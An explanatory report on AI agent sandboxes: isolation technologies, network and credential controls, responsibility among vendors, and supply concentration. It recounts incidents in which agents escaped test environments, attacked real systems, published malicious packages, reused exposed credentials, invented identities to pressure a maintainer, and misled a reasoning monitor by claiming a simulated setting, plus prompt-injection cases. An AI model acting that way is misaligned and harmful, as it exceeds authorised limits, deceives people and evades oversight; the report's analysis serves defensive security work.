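# Agent sandbox providers and the concentration of safety responsibility

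## What an agent sandbox is and who stands behind it

An agent sandbox is an isolated computing environment that runs an AI agent's code and limits what that code can reach. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or calling web services, with little human review of each step. An organisation that uses agents can build its own sandboxes or rent them from a sandbox vendor, which may be a specialist such as Modal, Daytona or E2B, or a large cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). If the sandbox is what stops an agent from doing harm, the firms that supply it hold part of the responsibility for AI safety, even if they have never trained a model.

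### Why an agent needs a computer of its own

A language model by itself only produces text, and the software around it turns it into an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software gives the model the user's message, descriptions of the available tools and any relevant stored facts, such as the user's location. The model's output specifies a tool and its inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and passes the longer list back to the model. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps.

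For many tasks, an agent needs to run programs, which may have access to the files, passwords and network connections of the machine they run on. On an employee's laptop, that can include nearly everything the employee has access to. Kahn (2026), in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*, gives the usual case for instead using a virtual machine, a computer that software simulates on a larger one. It keeps working after the employee shuts the laptop, and its owner can limit it to the software and network access the task needs. These limits lower the chance that the agent does unauthorised damage or that an outsider hijacks it to get at sensitive data, commonly through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent will read.

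*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as the adversary because a planted instruction and a mistake by the model can delete the same files. This approach doesn't require deciding in advance why an agent might misbehave.

Many agents run with no sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was 68 people, recruited largely through Prasakis's professional and university networks, and the paper is about agents on developers' own machines, so the survey is weak evidence about agents that companies run as a service.

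Model developers, the companies that train the models, need sandboxes too. Kahn reports that leading AI companies use Daytona's sandboxes to let models practise tasks repeatedly during training and testing, and Daytona counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. This work needs many machines quickly. Kahn reports that an ordinary virtual machine from a large cloud takes between 30 seconds and many minutes to set up, while Daytona's chief executive, Ivan Burazin, says his company takes 60 milliseconds. *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* (Venkatapathy and Jnagal, 2026) explains that Google built a new service because the traditional services could not run hundreds of millions of agents.

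### One task, from request to deletion

A company whose agent turns its clients' sales records into charts might rent sandboxes from Modal. The company would be Modal's customer. Modal's *Sandboxes* describes the stages each sandbox goes through.

The customer's software requests a sandbox from Modal. Modal registers the sandbox and gives it an identifier, but does not yet give it any computing power. Modal then assigns the sandbox to a machine, which sets aside processor time and memory and loads the files and programs the customer has chosen. Once the sandbox has started, the customer's software can send commands to it. The model, which normally runs elsewhere, writes a short program to read the sales records. The customer's software runs that program in the sandbox and passes the output or error message back to the model, which writes the next program.

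A sandbox may need access to different outside services at different stages of a task. Vercel, another vendor, shows how a customer can restrict access in phases. The sandbox first fetches its input from a storage service. Before the agent's own code runs, the customer blocks every address except the one the agent uses to reach its model. Afterwards, the customer opens a single storage address for uploading the results, then blocks all access.

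The sandbox ends when its main program exits, the customer terminates it, it runs out of memory, or it reaches its time limit. On Modal, the time limit is five minutes by default and 24 hours at most. Once the sandbox ends, no more commands can run in it. To keep any work, the customer has to put it in separate storage or save a copy of the files.

Customers can also choose to keep a sandbox instead of deleting it. Modal describes how to keep a pool of sandboxes open and reuse them for new tasks. AWS sells a service that suspends an idle sandbox, with its memory and disk intact, and resumes it when the next request arrives. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a fresh, short-lived sandbox for every session, because a sandbox reused across users can carry contamination from one to the next.

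### What the code shares with its neighbours

Vendors commonly run sandboxes for many unrelated customers on one physical machine. The isolation boundary is the technical barrier between the code in a sandbox and everything outside it. Its strength depends mostly on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. To open a file or start another program, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call.

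Containers are the lightest kind of isolation. Every container on a machine makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out. Linux can restrict which calls a container may make, but the same kernel enforces those restrictions. The developers of gVisor, a sandboxing system that began at Google, add that such restrictions offer little protection unless someone tailors them to the particular program. That is difficult for an agent, which keeps writing new programs.

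gVisor puts a second, intermediate kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that does a kernel's job for the sandbox. When code in the sandbox requests its own process number, for example, gVisor supplies one from its own table and the host's kernel never comes into it. Some requests do require help from the host, and for those gVisor makes a limited set of calls of its own. Its developers' security argument is that an attacker would have to defeat both gVisor and the host's kernel, which have no code in common. The price is slower running for programs that make a lot of system calls, and any kernel feature that the developers have not rebuilt is unavailable.

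A virtual machine gives each sandbox its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware helps enforce the separation. Sandboxes on the same physical machine still share that machine and its hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines. Even gVisor's developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, though each one has to reserve memory and start a full operating system. Firecracker, which Amazon created, reduces this overhead with a stripped-down way of running small virtual machines (microVMs). *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in microVMs, includes a comparison that gives start-up times of "low hundreds of milliseconds". In *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, gVisor's developers claim that gVisor uses less memory when idle and starts faster than microVMs.

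Vendors have made different choices, as comparisons by InfoQ (2026) and Prasakis and Modal's own documents show.

| Isolation | What neighbours share | Sandboxes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel and the physical machine | Cloudflare; Daytona, which also uses microVMs |
| Intermediate kernel (gVisor) | The host's kernel, reached only through gVisor, and the physical machine | Google's GKE Agent Sandbox; Modal |
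| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the physical machine | AWS Lambda MicroVMs; E2B; Vercel; Modal, which offers virtual machines as well as gVisor |

These distinctions are changing. In November 2026, AWS introduced a product that gives containers their own virtual-machine boundary. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) connects the product to the rise of agents.

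Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine by itself stops an attack that infers secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor. Hostile code inside a sandbox can also use everything the customer has configured the sandbox to reach, which matters more for agents.

### Network access and credentials

An agent can leak a file without breaking through the kernel if it can upload the file. Tuttle (2026) writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*: "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." Tuttle works for Vercel, which sells egress control, but the point holds regardless. Egress control, or outbound network control, restricts which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. It protects the customer's data from theft and other people from an agent that uses the sandbox as a base for attacks.

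Modal's *Networking and security* lists three restrictions. The customer can block all outbound traffic, permit only certain ranges of IP addresses, or permit only certain domain names. To apply the domain rule, Modal reads the site name at the start of an encrypted connection. It does not decrypt the rest, so it can tell where the traffic is going but not what it contains. Permitting one domain name can also open a path to other sites that share the same infrastructure, as E2B warns in *Internet access*.

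Providers differ in what network access they allow when the customer sets no rule. Modal describes its sandboxes as secure by default, meaning that they accept no incoming connections and cannot access the customer's other resources on Modal, but they can contact any public address. E2B also leaves internet access on. Docker's sandboxes, which run on a developer's own machine, block outbound web traffic until a rule permits it, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. Allowing outbound access is practical because agents constantly need to install packages or fetch code, and a fully disconnected sandbox is useless for much of that work.

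Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software into other services, need separate handling. The simplest method is to place the key inside the sandbox as a setting, and Modal's guide shows customers how. But every program in the sandbox can then read the key, and hostile code can copy it out and use it long after the sandbox is gone, as Tuttle observes. The alternative is to keep the real key outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the sandbox holds a meaningless placeholder, and a checkpoint on the host swaps in the real key only when a request is on its way to an approved destination. Vercel and E2B offer versions of this. It prevents the agent from copying the key, though the agent can still misuse the approved service while it has access.

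### The parties

Six kinds of party are involved in agent sandboxing or harmed by it. In the list below, each indented party supplies the one it sits under.

- Customer: rents the sandbox and decides what the agent in it may do, including its network rules and credentials.
  - Model developer: trained the model that drives the agent, and so influences what the agent attempts.
  - Sandbox vendor: runs the sandbox service, picks the kinds of isolation on offer and sets the defaults.
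    - Host cloud: owns the machines that a specialist vendor rents. Meridian Labs, in its software for running sandboxes on Modal, lets the user choose among AWS, Google and Oracle.
    - Maker of the isolation software: writes and repairs the isolation boundary itself. Amazon built Firecracker, uses it in its own services and released it as open source; in November 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for shared cloud software, accepted gVisor as a project, as Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, announced.
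- Third party: anyone harmed by an agent who has no contract with the sandbox vendor, such as the companies whose systems OpenAI's models breached in the incident that Just Security calls the OpenAI/Hugging Face case.

One company can fill several of these roles. AWS is a sandbox vendor, a host cloud and the maker of Firecracker. OpenAI and Anthropic develop models and are also Daytona's customers. The arrangement can also vary between deals. E2B will run its sandboxes either in its own cloud or in the customer's own AWS or Google account. In the second case, the customer deals with the host cloud directly.

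### Three senses of "responsible"

People who argue over who is responsible for an agent often mean different things by "responsible". Suppose a clinic's agent reads a document with a planted instruction in it and uploads patient records to a stranger's server. The isolation boundary holds, but the sandbox can contact any address because the clinic never changed that default.

More than one party had the technical ability to prevent the harm. The clinic could have used a short list of permitted addresses, the vendor could have set a stricter default, and the model developer could perhaps have provided a model that better resists planted instructions.

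Whether someone has a contractual duty to prevent the harm depends on what they promised and to whom. The vendor may have promised to keep customers' sandboxes separate from each other but made no promise about where a sandbox sends its traffic. The patients have no contract with the vendor, so none of its contractual promises were made to them.

Legal liability is the obligation to pay or answer for harm after it happens. A court or a statute can impose it on a party that promised nothing, or can leave the loss with the victim. These three kinds of responsibility may fall on three different parties. For instance, the maintainers of open-source isolation software might be the only people who can fix a flaw quickly, yet have no contract with anyone the flaw exposes.

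### The argument about sandbox vendors

The case for worrying about sandbox vendors in particular runs in five steps.

1. An agent's environment enforces much of its safety. Training can make a model less likely to attempt something harmful, and the sandbox limits the damage when it makes the attempt anyway.
2. That environment comes from few suppliers, or rests on few shared parts. The two can come apart: there could be dozens of competing vendors, all running Firecracker on the same company's machines.
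3. So one supplier's failure exposes many users. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they depend on the same thing.
4. Suppliers bear little of the loss. Contracts may contain a liability cap, a term that sets the most one party can owe the other, and third parties have no contract to claim under.
5. So suppliers spend too little on preventing it. "Too little" here means less than they would spend if the whole loss were theirs.

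The last step is the standard economic reasoning about an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Suppose a weakness in a vendor's isolation has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so a repair that costs $300,000 a year is worth making. But if the vendor expects to pay only 5% of any damage, its own expected loss is $50,000 a year, and a vendor that considers only its own expected loss will not make the repair.

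## How much of an agent's safety a sandbox can carry

The argument about sandbox vendors begins with the claim that an agent's environment enforces much of its safety. The incidents of 2026 support the narrower claim that a sandbox can enforce limits that a model's training can't guarantee. But in at least two of the year's four main incidents, the agent left through an open network connection without breaking any part of the sandbox.

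### Containment and three other safeguards

Containment at the infrastructure layer means that the kernel, the hypervisor, the network or a credential checkpoint enforces limits on an agent from outside the model, so the limits apply whatever the model outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security in the system around it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) identifies agent sandboxing with the confinement problem, for which researchers formalised requirements half a century ago.

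Training changes what the model is likely to attempt. Through permissions, the customer decides which tools, files, addresses and credentials the agent gets. With monitoring, people or software watch what the agent does and step in, sometimes after the damage is done.

Permissions and containment are easy to confuse because the customer writes a rule and the sandbox enforces it. Containment worked at the clinic whose agent uploaded patient records, but the clinic's rule let the agent connect to any address.

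Containment has one clear advantage over training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which rates twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, finds that further training of a finished model can remove the safeguards inside it, while controls outside the model can persist. However, those ratings assume that whoever deploys the model cooperates, and a sandbox does little to restrain a customer who wants it open.

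### An agent breaks the isolation boundary

Vendors are most directly responsible when an agent exploits a flaw in the isolation boundary. The vendor, the host cloud or the maker of the isolation software can repair the hypervisor on a rented machine. The customer can only limit the damage, for instance by keeping valuable data out of the sandbox, and the model developer can try to train the model not to attack its surroundings.

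In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. OpenAI both developed the models and operated the environment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that the agents got past the isolation through shared infrastructure. Any service that a sandbox can contact may therefore offer a way out, even if the virtual machine is strong.

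### Harm through a permitted channel

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Each agent worked in a virtual machine and had to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the model developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

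In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

A stronger isolation boundary would not have prevented the activity. AISI could have prevented it with finer network rules, which it already used in all its other evaluations. It could also have watched the exercise in real time. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. The model developers might also have prevented it by building models that do not deceive strangers to finish a task.

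A sandbox vendor could have contributed little beyond better network controls, and even those have limits. The malicious proposal appeared on GitHub, where agents routinely download code. A rule that allows a site by name allows both downloading and posting. To allow only downloading, the vendor would have to inspect the requests, which Modal's domain rule leaves encrypted.

### A credential that opens too much

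Suppose a company gives its agent a key to its whole customer database for a task that only requires reading one table. A planted instruction can then lead the agent to copy or delete everything. Keeping the key outside the sandbox would not stop this, because the database would still receive a valid request. The company could prevent this by granting a key that can only read that table, if the database's supplier offers one.

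Tight permissions reduce a customer's exposure but make an agent less useful, as *ClawLess* (2026) explains, so customers have a reason to grant too much access. Customers also can't easily list an agent's data sources in advance, because the agent finds them as it works, whereas traditional software retrieves data from a fixed set of places. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes security tests of two systems that both let agents run any code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and outbound network access. Two systems are too few to show how common this is.

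Agents also use credentials that nobody gave them. OpenAI (2026) reports that during AISI's exercise, its GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub key that another developer's agent had left in public. CX Today reports that OpenAI has found further cases of models using exposed credentials. Keeping the customer's own keys out of the sandbox doesn't prevent this. The sandbox can prevent it only by blocking access to the exposed key or to the account it opens.

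### Internet access left on by mistake

ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, ran the environments behind separate disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular builds simulated companies and tests whether a model can break into them. In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a production database.

The prompts in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The scenario's fictional company also shared its name with a real domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff normally check for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was little known. An OpenAI model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI says this involved no sophisticated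 escape.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in the environments of its partner Irregular. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident from Irregular's environments. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

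Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, and one firm's error affected three model developers.

Irregular could have prevented the incidents by checking every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and accepts that both could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly. It also thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

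A sandbox vendor's default could matter in a case like this, because forgetting to set a rule is harmless if the sandbox blocks outbound traffic until someone permits it. It is unclear whether such a default would have helped Irregular, which says that some of its evaluations need controlled internet access. If someone had opened the connection for one test and left it open for another, a stricter default would have made no difference.

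Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which strongly supports the claim that containment matters. In its follow-up simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply to the real world, but 30% is still far too high to rely on training alone.

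Monitoring had mixed results in the same assessment. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim, which would have had no effect on a blocked network connection.

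In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the model's training to behave well. It now says its models discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and acted recklessly. So the model developer shares responsibility even when an open connection made the harm possible.

### Who ran the environments that failed

The WorkOS incident is harder to classify. WorkOS sells login and user management software to other companies. On October 25, 2026, an outside agent got into an internal tool that WorkOS's sales teams used to look up accounts. On October 30, the agent copied records in bulk, including contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions.

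A security researcher then came forward. The researcher had been testing an agent with ARTEX, an AI framework for simulated attacks, and said that it had escaped its isolated environment. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) names four gaps in the company's own controls:

- Anyone on the internet could send requests to the tool.
- The tool accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development.
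- Nothing limited how quickly a user could extract records.
- Monitoring missed the agent for five days, until an employee noticed unusual activity in a connected system.

WorkOS says the incident would have been "mitigated or prevented entirely" with those controls in place. Barriers other than the sandbox could therefore have stopped the agent. But WorkOS was a third party with no say in how the researcher contained the agent, and the customers whose records leaked had even less control.

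Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) notes that neither WorkOS nor the researcher has publicly explained how the agent got out. "Escaped" could mean a broken isolation boundary or an open connection like Irregular's.

| Incident | Who ran the agent's environment | How the agent got out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, a model developer | It exploited a previously unknown flaw |
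| AISI's exercise | AISI, a government evaluator | It used internet access that AISI had allowed |
| Irregular's tests | Irregular, a commercial evaluator | It used internet access that a configuration error had left open |
| WorkOS | An unnamed security researcher | Not publicly explained |

A laboratory, two evaluators and a researcher ran these four environments, and none was acting as a sandbox vendor. This is only weak evidence that vendors' sandboxes are safer. All four cases began as security tests, in which an agent is told to attack, often with its usual safeguards off. Model developers also have unusual resources for finding such incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. A company that rents sandboxes for work such as making sales charts may never search its logs for similar intrusions.

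### How many agents run in a sandbox

A sandbox can't protect anyone who runs the agent outside it. Of the 68 coding-agent users whom Prasakis surveyed, 35 had never used a sandbox and seven had stopped using one. Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered using one, and nine thought the benefit didn't justify the effort.

Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects the true share of sandbox users to be lower. There is also an error in the other direction, because seven of the people who had "never" used a sandbox also answered that their coding agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. Counting them as users raises the share from 38% to 49%. It is plausible that most people run coding agents without a sandbox, but the survey can't establish this, and the answer depends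 on what counts as a sandbox.

Model developers supply the built-in sandboxes, which Prasakis lists for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build. These sandboxes use lighter isolation than a virtual machine, such as restrictions that the computer's own kernel enforces. Anthropic also supplies filters with its released models, and Claude Code has an automatic mode that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. The customer still has to decide which files and credentials the agent gets, which sites it needs, and whether the work calls for stronger isolation.

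*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds no shared opinion on sandbox design among the experienced developers it studies. One recommends a sandbox that restricts access to files, secrets and network connections, but has not seen good enough documentation of built-in sandboxes to trust them. Another gives the agent access to the whole projects folder and mentions no further limits.

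### Whose job is the configuration?

A sandbox vendor could object that most of these are configuration failures. AISI chose to allow internet access, Irregular left it on, and customers decide which keys to hand over. The vendor can't tell whether a given agent should be downloading code or working offline. The customer knows the task, so on this view the customer should be responsible.

Customers can choose only from the settings a sandbox offers. SideKernel, the sandbox that Prasakis built, can either block all outbound traffic except the connection to the Claude model or allow everything. It can't permit individual sites, so a developer whose agent needs one package site has to open the whole internet. The four other working products in Prasakis's comparison could permit chosen sites, but only Docker's showed the user which sites the sandbox had contacted.

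Customers who never look at the settings also depend on the defaults for their safety. CyberScoop describes an example from ServiceNow's AI agents, though it involved permissions between agents rather than a sandbox. The default settings automatically grouped agents into teams. Researchers showed that a user with few privileges could plant instructions that a more powerful agent would later process, and that this agent could recruit others. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

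The vendor's objection is convincing in AISI's case, because AISI had finer network controls and chose not to use them in this exercise. It fails where the product doesn't offer the rule the customer needs. The difficult cases are in between, where a control exists but is off by default, as outbound restrictions are on Modal and E2B. It could be switched on by the customer for one task or by the vendor for everyone. A stricter default would make every customer do extra work to permit the sites they need, and would mainly benefit those who would otherwise forget to set a rule.

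## How concentrated the supply of sandboxes is

The more agents depend on one sandbox vendor, the more harm a bad default or a flaw in its isolation can do. Many agents can be exposed to a single failure in three different ways, and people often call all of them "concentration":

- **Market concentration:** a few vendors make most of the sales.
- **Common dependence:** many vendors rent machines from the same host cloud, or rely on the same outside service.
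- **Common component:** many vendors use the same isolation software, whoever owns the machines.

On current evidence, the sandbox market is crowded, the clouds that vendors rent from are moderately concentrated, and the isolation software is the most concentrated part. A customer can prepare for one vendor's failure by keeping an account with another, but that won't help much if both vendors rent from a cloud that fails. Spreading work over several clouds won't help if the flaw is in software that all of them run.

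### The vendors and their size

Modal publishes the most about its size. In October 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $15.75 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports that its annual revenue run rate has passed $1 billion, that its sandboxes bring in $300 million a year, and that it has started close to 3 billion of them since 2023. Figures in this market go out of date within months. In May, Modal (2026) reported just over $300 million in total annual revenue, more than a third of it from sandboxes, and just over 1 billion sandboxes started. It therefore seems to have started more sandboxes in the next five months than in the previous three years.

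Daytona is much smaller. Kahn reports that it raised $60 million in October at a $1 billion valuation, and that its revenue grew 25-fold between January and September. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, its customers include the chipmaker Nvidia and two companies that make coding agents, Cursor and Cognition.

E2B raised only $21 million in its 2025 funding round, but by number of sandboxes it is closer to Modal. It passed one billion sandboxes in June 2026 and two billion by October. It also reports that 94 of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, have signed up. A sign-up can be one engineer trying the product, so this figure is weak evidence of how much those companies depend on E2B.

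These specialists compete with much larger companies. AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell isolated environments for code written by a model, as do Cloudflare and Vercel, which mainly host websites and web applications. Daytona's chief executive, Ivan Burazin, told Kahn that many investors had asked why anyone needed his company when AWS could do the same thing. He answered that the large clouds had built nearly everything on a few core services and would have to create a new company inside the old one to match Daytona's speed, though he conceded that they could. Google's Agent Compute Engine and AWS's Lambda MicroVMs suggest that both companies are trying to compete with the specialists.

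AI companies have also begun to buy sandbox vendors. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Ona (formerly Gitpod), a German company that runs agents in cloud sandboxes. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Run Codex Coding Agents for Hours* (2026), the deal needed regulatory approval, and Ona's whole team would join the group behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In September Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, bought the sandbox vendor Blaxel for an undisclosed price. *Baseten acquires AI agent sandbox startup Blaxel* (Dina, 2026) reports that Blaxel will keep selling its product.

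Neither deal joins two large sandbox vendors, but under the Ona deal the company that trains the model would also own the sandbox. A customer who runs Codex in that sandbox would have no independent vendor between the model developer and the outside world.

### Measuring market concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of the market. A monopoly has an index of 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny sellers has an index near zero. Because the shares are squared, large sellers count for much more than small ones.

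Take an invented sandbox market in which six vendors have 40, 20, 15, 10, 10 and 5 percent of sales:

40² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5² = 1,600 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,450

This is about as concentrated as a market with four equal sellers, which would have an index of 2,500. The US Justice Department treats a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The index would rise by 200 if the two vendors with 10 percent each merged, but it would not change if a company from outside the market bought one of them, as OpenAI and Baseten more or less did.

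Nobody has published real market shares for agent sandboxes, and the vendors' own figures aren't enough to work them out. Modal's 3 billion sandboxes and E2B's 2 billion can't be compared directly, because a sandbox that runs for a second counts the same as one that runs for a day. Revenue would be a better measure, but the large clouds don't report what they earn from sandboxes.

It is also unclear what belongs in the market. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Burazin told Kahn that every chat has its own computer. By his rough estimate, serving 100 million users would take $2.8 billion worth of sandboxes, several times what Modal earns from sandboxes in a year. Burazin sells sandboxes, so he has an interest in a high estimate. Still, if even a few of the biggest users of sandboxes build their own, most agents could end up running outside the market.

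Good figures exist for the general cloud market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026.

| Cloud provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

Adding the smaller companies that Synergy lists brings the index for 2026 to about 1,360, which indicates a moderately concentrated market. The index has probably fallen, since the three largest providers alone contributed 1,410 points a year earlier and now contribute 1,293.

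These shares help show whose machines sandboxes are likely to run on, but not who sells the sandboxes. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in that quarter, and Modal's sandboxes account for less than 0.05% of that.

The index can also fail to show that vendors depend on the same supplier. A market of ten vendors with equal shares has an index of 1,000, which looks competitive. But if all ten rent their machines from one cloud, the index for host clouds is 10,000.

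### Why shared parts matter so much

Suppose three vendors each have a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0008 percent, which is once in 125,000 years.

Now suppose all three vendors use the same isolation software, and that software has a 1 percent chance each year of a flaw that breaks all of them. The chance that all three fail together is then at least 1 percent a year. That is more than a thousand times higher than if their failures were independent, even if each vendor's own risk is still 2 percent.

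The shared software does have one advantage, a lower chance that at least one vendor fails in a given year. If each vendor's total risk is 2 percent, that chance is about 5.9 percent when the vendors are independent and about 4 percent when they share the software, because some of the failures coincide. The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases.

Whether a customer gains from using several vendors depends on which risk it wants to reduce. If it needs somewhere to run its agents, one working vendor is enough, so it should want vendors with nothing in common. But if it gives them all the same confidential data, that data can leak through any one of them, and each added vendor raises the risk, even if the vendors are independent.

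Real vendors overlap in some places and not in others.

| Sandbox service | Whose machines | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Modal | More than 20 clouds | gVisor, with virtual machines as an option |
| E2B | Google Cloud, or the customer's own AWS, Google or Microsoft account | Firecracker |
| Daytona | Regions that Daytona manages, or the customer's own machines | Containers and microVMs |
| Upstash | AWS, in a single region | Containers |
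| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | AWS | Firecracker |
| Google's GKE Agent Sandbox | Google Cloud | gVisor |

E2B rents its machines from Google and, as Vestbee notes, builds its isolation on Amazon's Firecracker. A serious failure at either company could affect E2B's customers. Modal and Google compete for customers, but both rely on gVisor. Containers, gVisor and Firecracker all depend on the Linux kernel, so a serious flaw in a part of the kernel they all use could affect most of the providers in the table at once.

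### The AWS outage of October 2025

The best test so far of shared dependence came on October 19 and 20, 2025, when a large part of AWS failed for about 14 and a half hours in us-east-1, a group of data centres in Northern Virginia. Rogers (2025) explains in *AWS outage* that a disproportionate share of customers' work runs there because it is AWS's oldest and most-used region, and usually its cheapest.

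AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the outage to a timing error in the software that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use, and programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system, the internet's directory. One AWS program writes plans for which addresses the name should lead to, and three copies of another program apply them.

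On the night of the outage, one copy was running unusually late and applied an old plan over a newer one. Another copy was clearing out old plans at the time and deleted the plan that had just gone into use. This left DynamoDB's name in the region with no address. The automation could not repair the entry, so engineers repaired it by hand.

They restored the directory entry in under three hours, but by then the failure had affected the system that manages AWS's physical servers. That system uses DynamoDB to maintain contact with each server. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that it stopped making progress, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon.

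That pattern is particularly bad for agents, because a sandbox vendor starts new environments all the time, and many last only minutes. A company that keeps the same servers running for months might hardly notice a problem with starting new ones.

Choosing another region did not fully protect AWS's customers either. Some people outside Northern Virginia couldn't sign in to AWS's management console. Some users of Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, couldn't log in anywhere in the world, because a defect made Redshift check their identity in Northern Virginia.

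An hours-long AWS outage in 2025 cut users off from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Snapchat, Venmo and many other services (SiliconANGLE, *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline*, 2025). Reuters' *Factbox-Amazon cloud outage* (2025) calls it the largest internet disruption since July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in hospitals, banks and airports.

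### What happened to the sandbox vendors

Modal reported trouble 24 minutes after the outage began. According to Modal's *Some services are down* (2025), six of its resources went down, including its ordinary computing functions. Modal did not name all six, so it is unclear whether its sandboxes were among them. Service partly recovered within a few hours but got worse again, and Modal closed the incident after just over 16 hours. One of the last problems was an unreliable connection to a data store that AWS runs.

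This limits how much Modal's long list of host clouds should reassure customers. *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that if one cloud has technical problems, customers' work can continue on the others. That is true of the machines that do the work, but a vendor also needs systems that accept requests, keep records and assign each job to a machine. If those systems depend on one cloud, an outage there may leave spare machines elsewhere idle. Modal may have reduced this dependence since.

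E2B was less affected, and its *Incidents* lists no sandbox outage that day. Its dashboard was unavailable to some users for over an hour, and customers had trouble preparing new sandbox templates that used software from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers. E2B blamed an unnamed provider. This was very probably AWS, because Instruqt's *Previous incidents* (2025) attributes Docker Hub's trouble that day to the AWS outage. The same problem stopped Instruqt, which runs practice environments for software training, from starting some of its own sandboxes. A vendor can therefore depend on AWS through a service like Docker Hub, even if it rents nothing from AWS.

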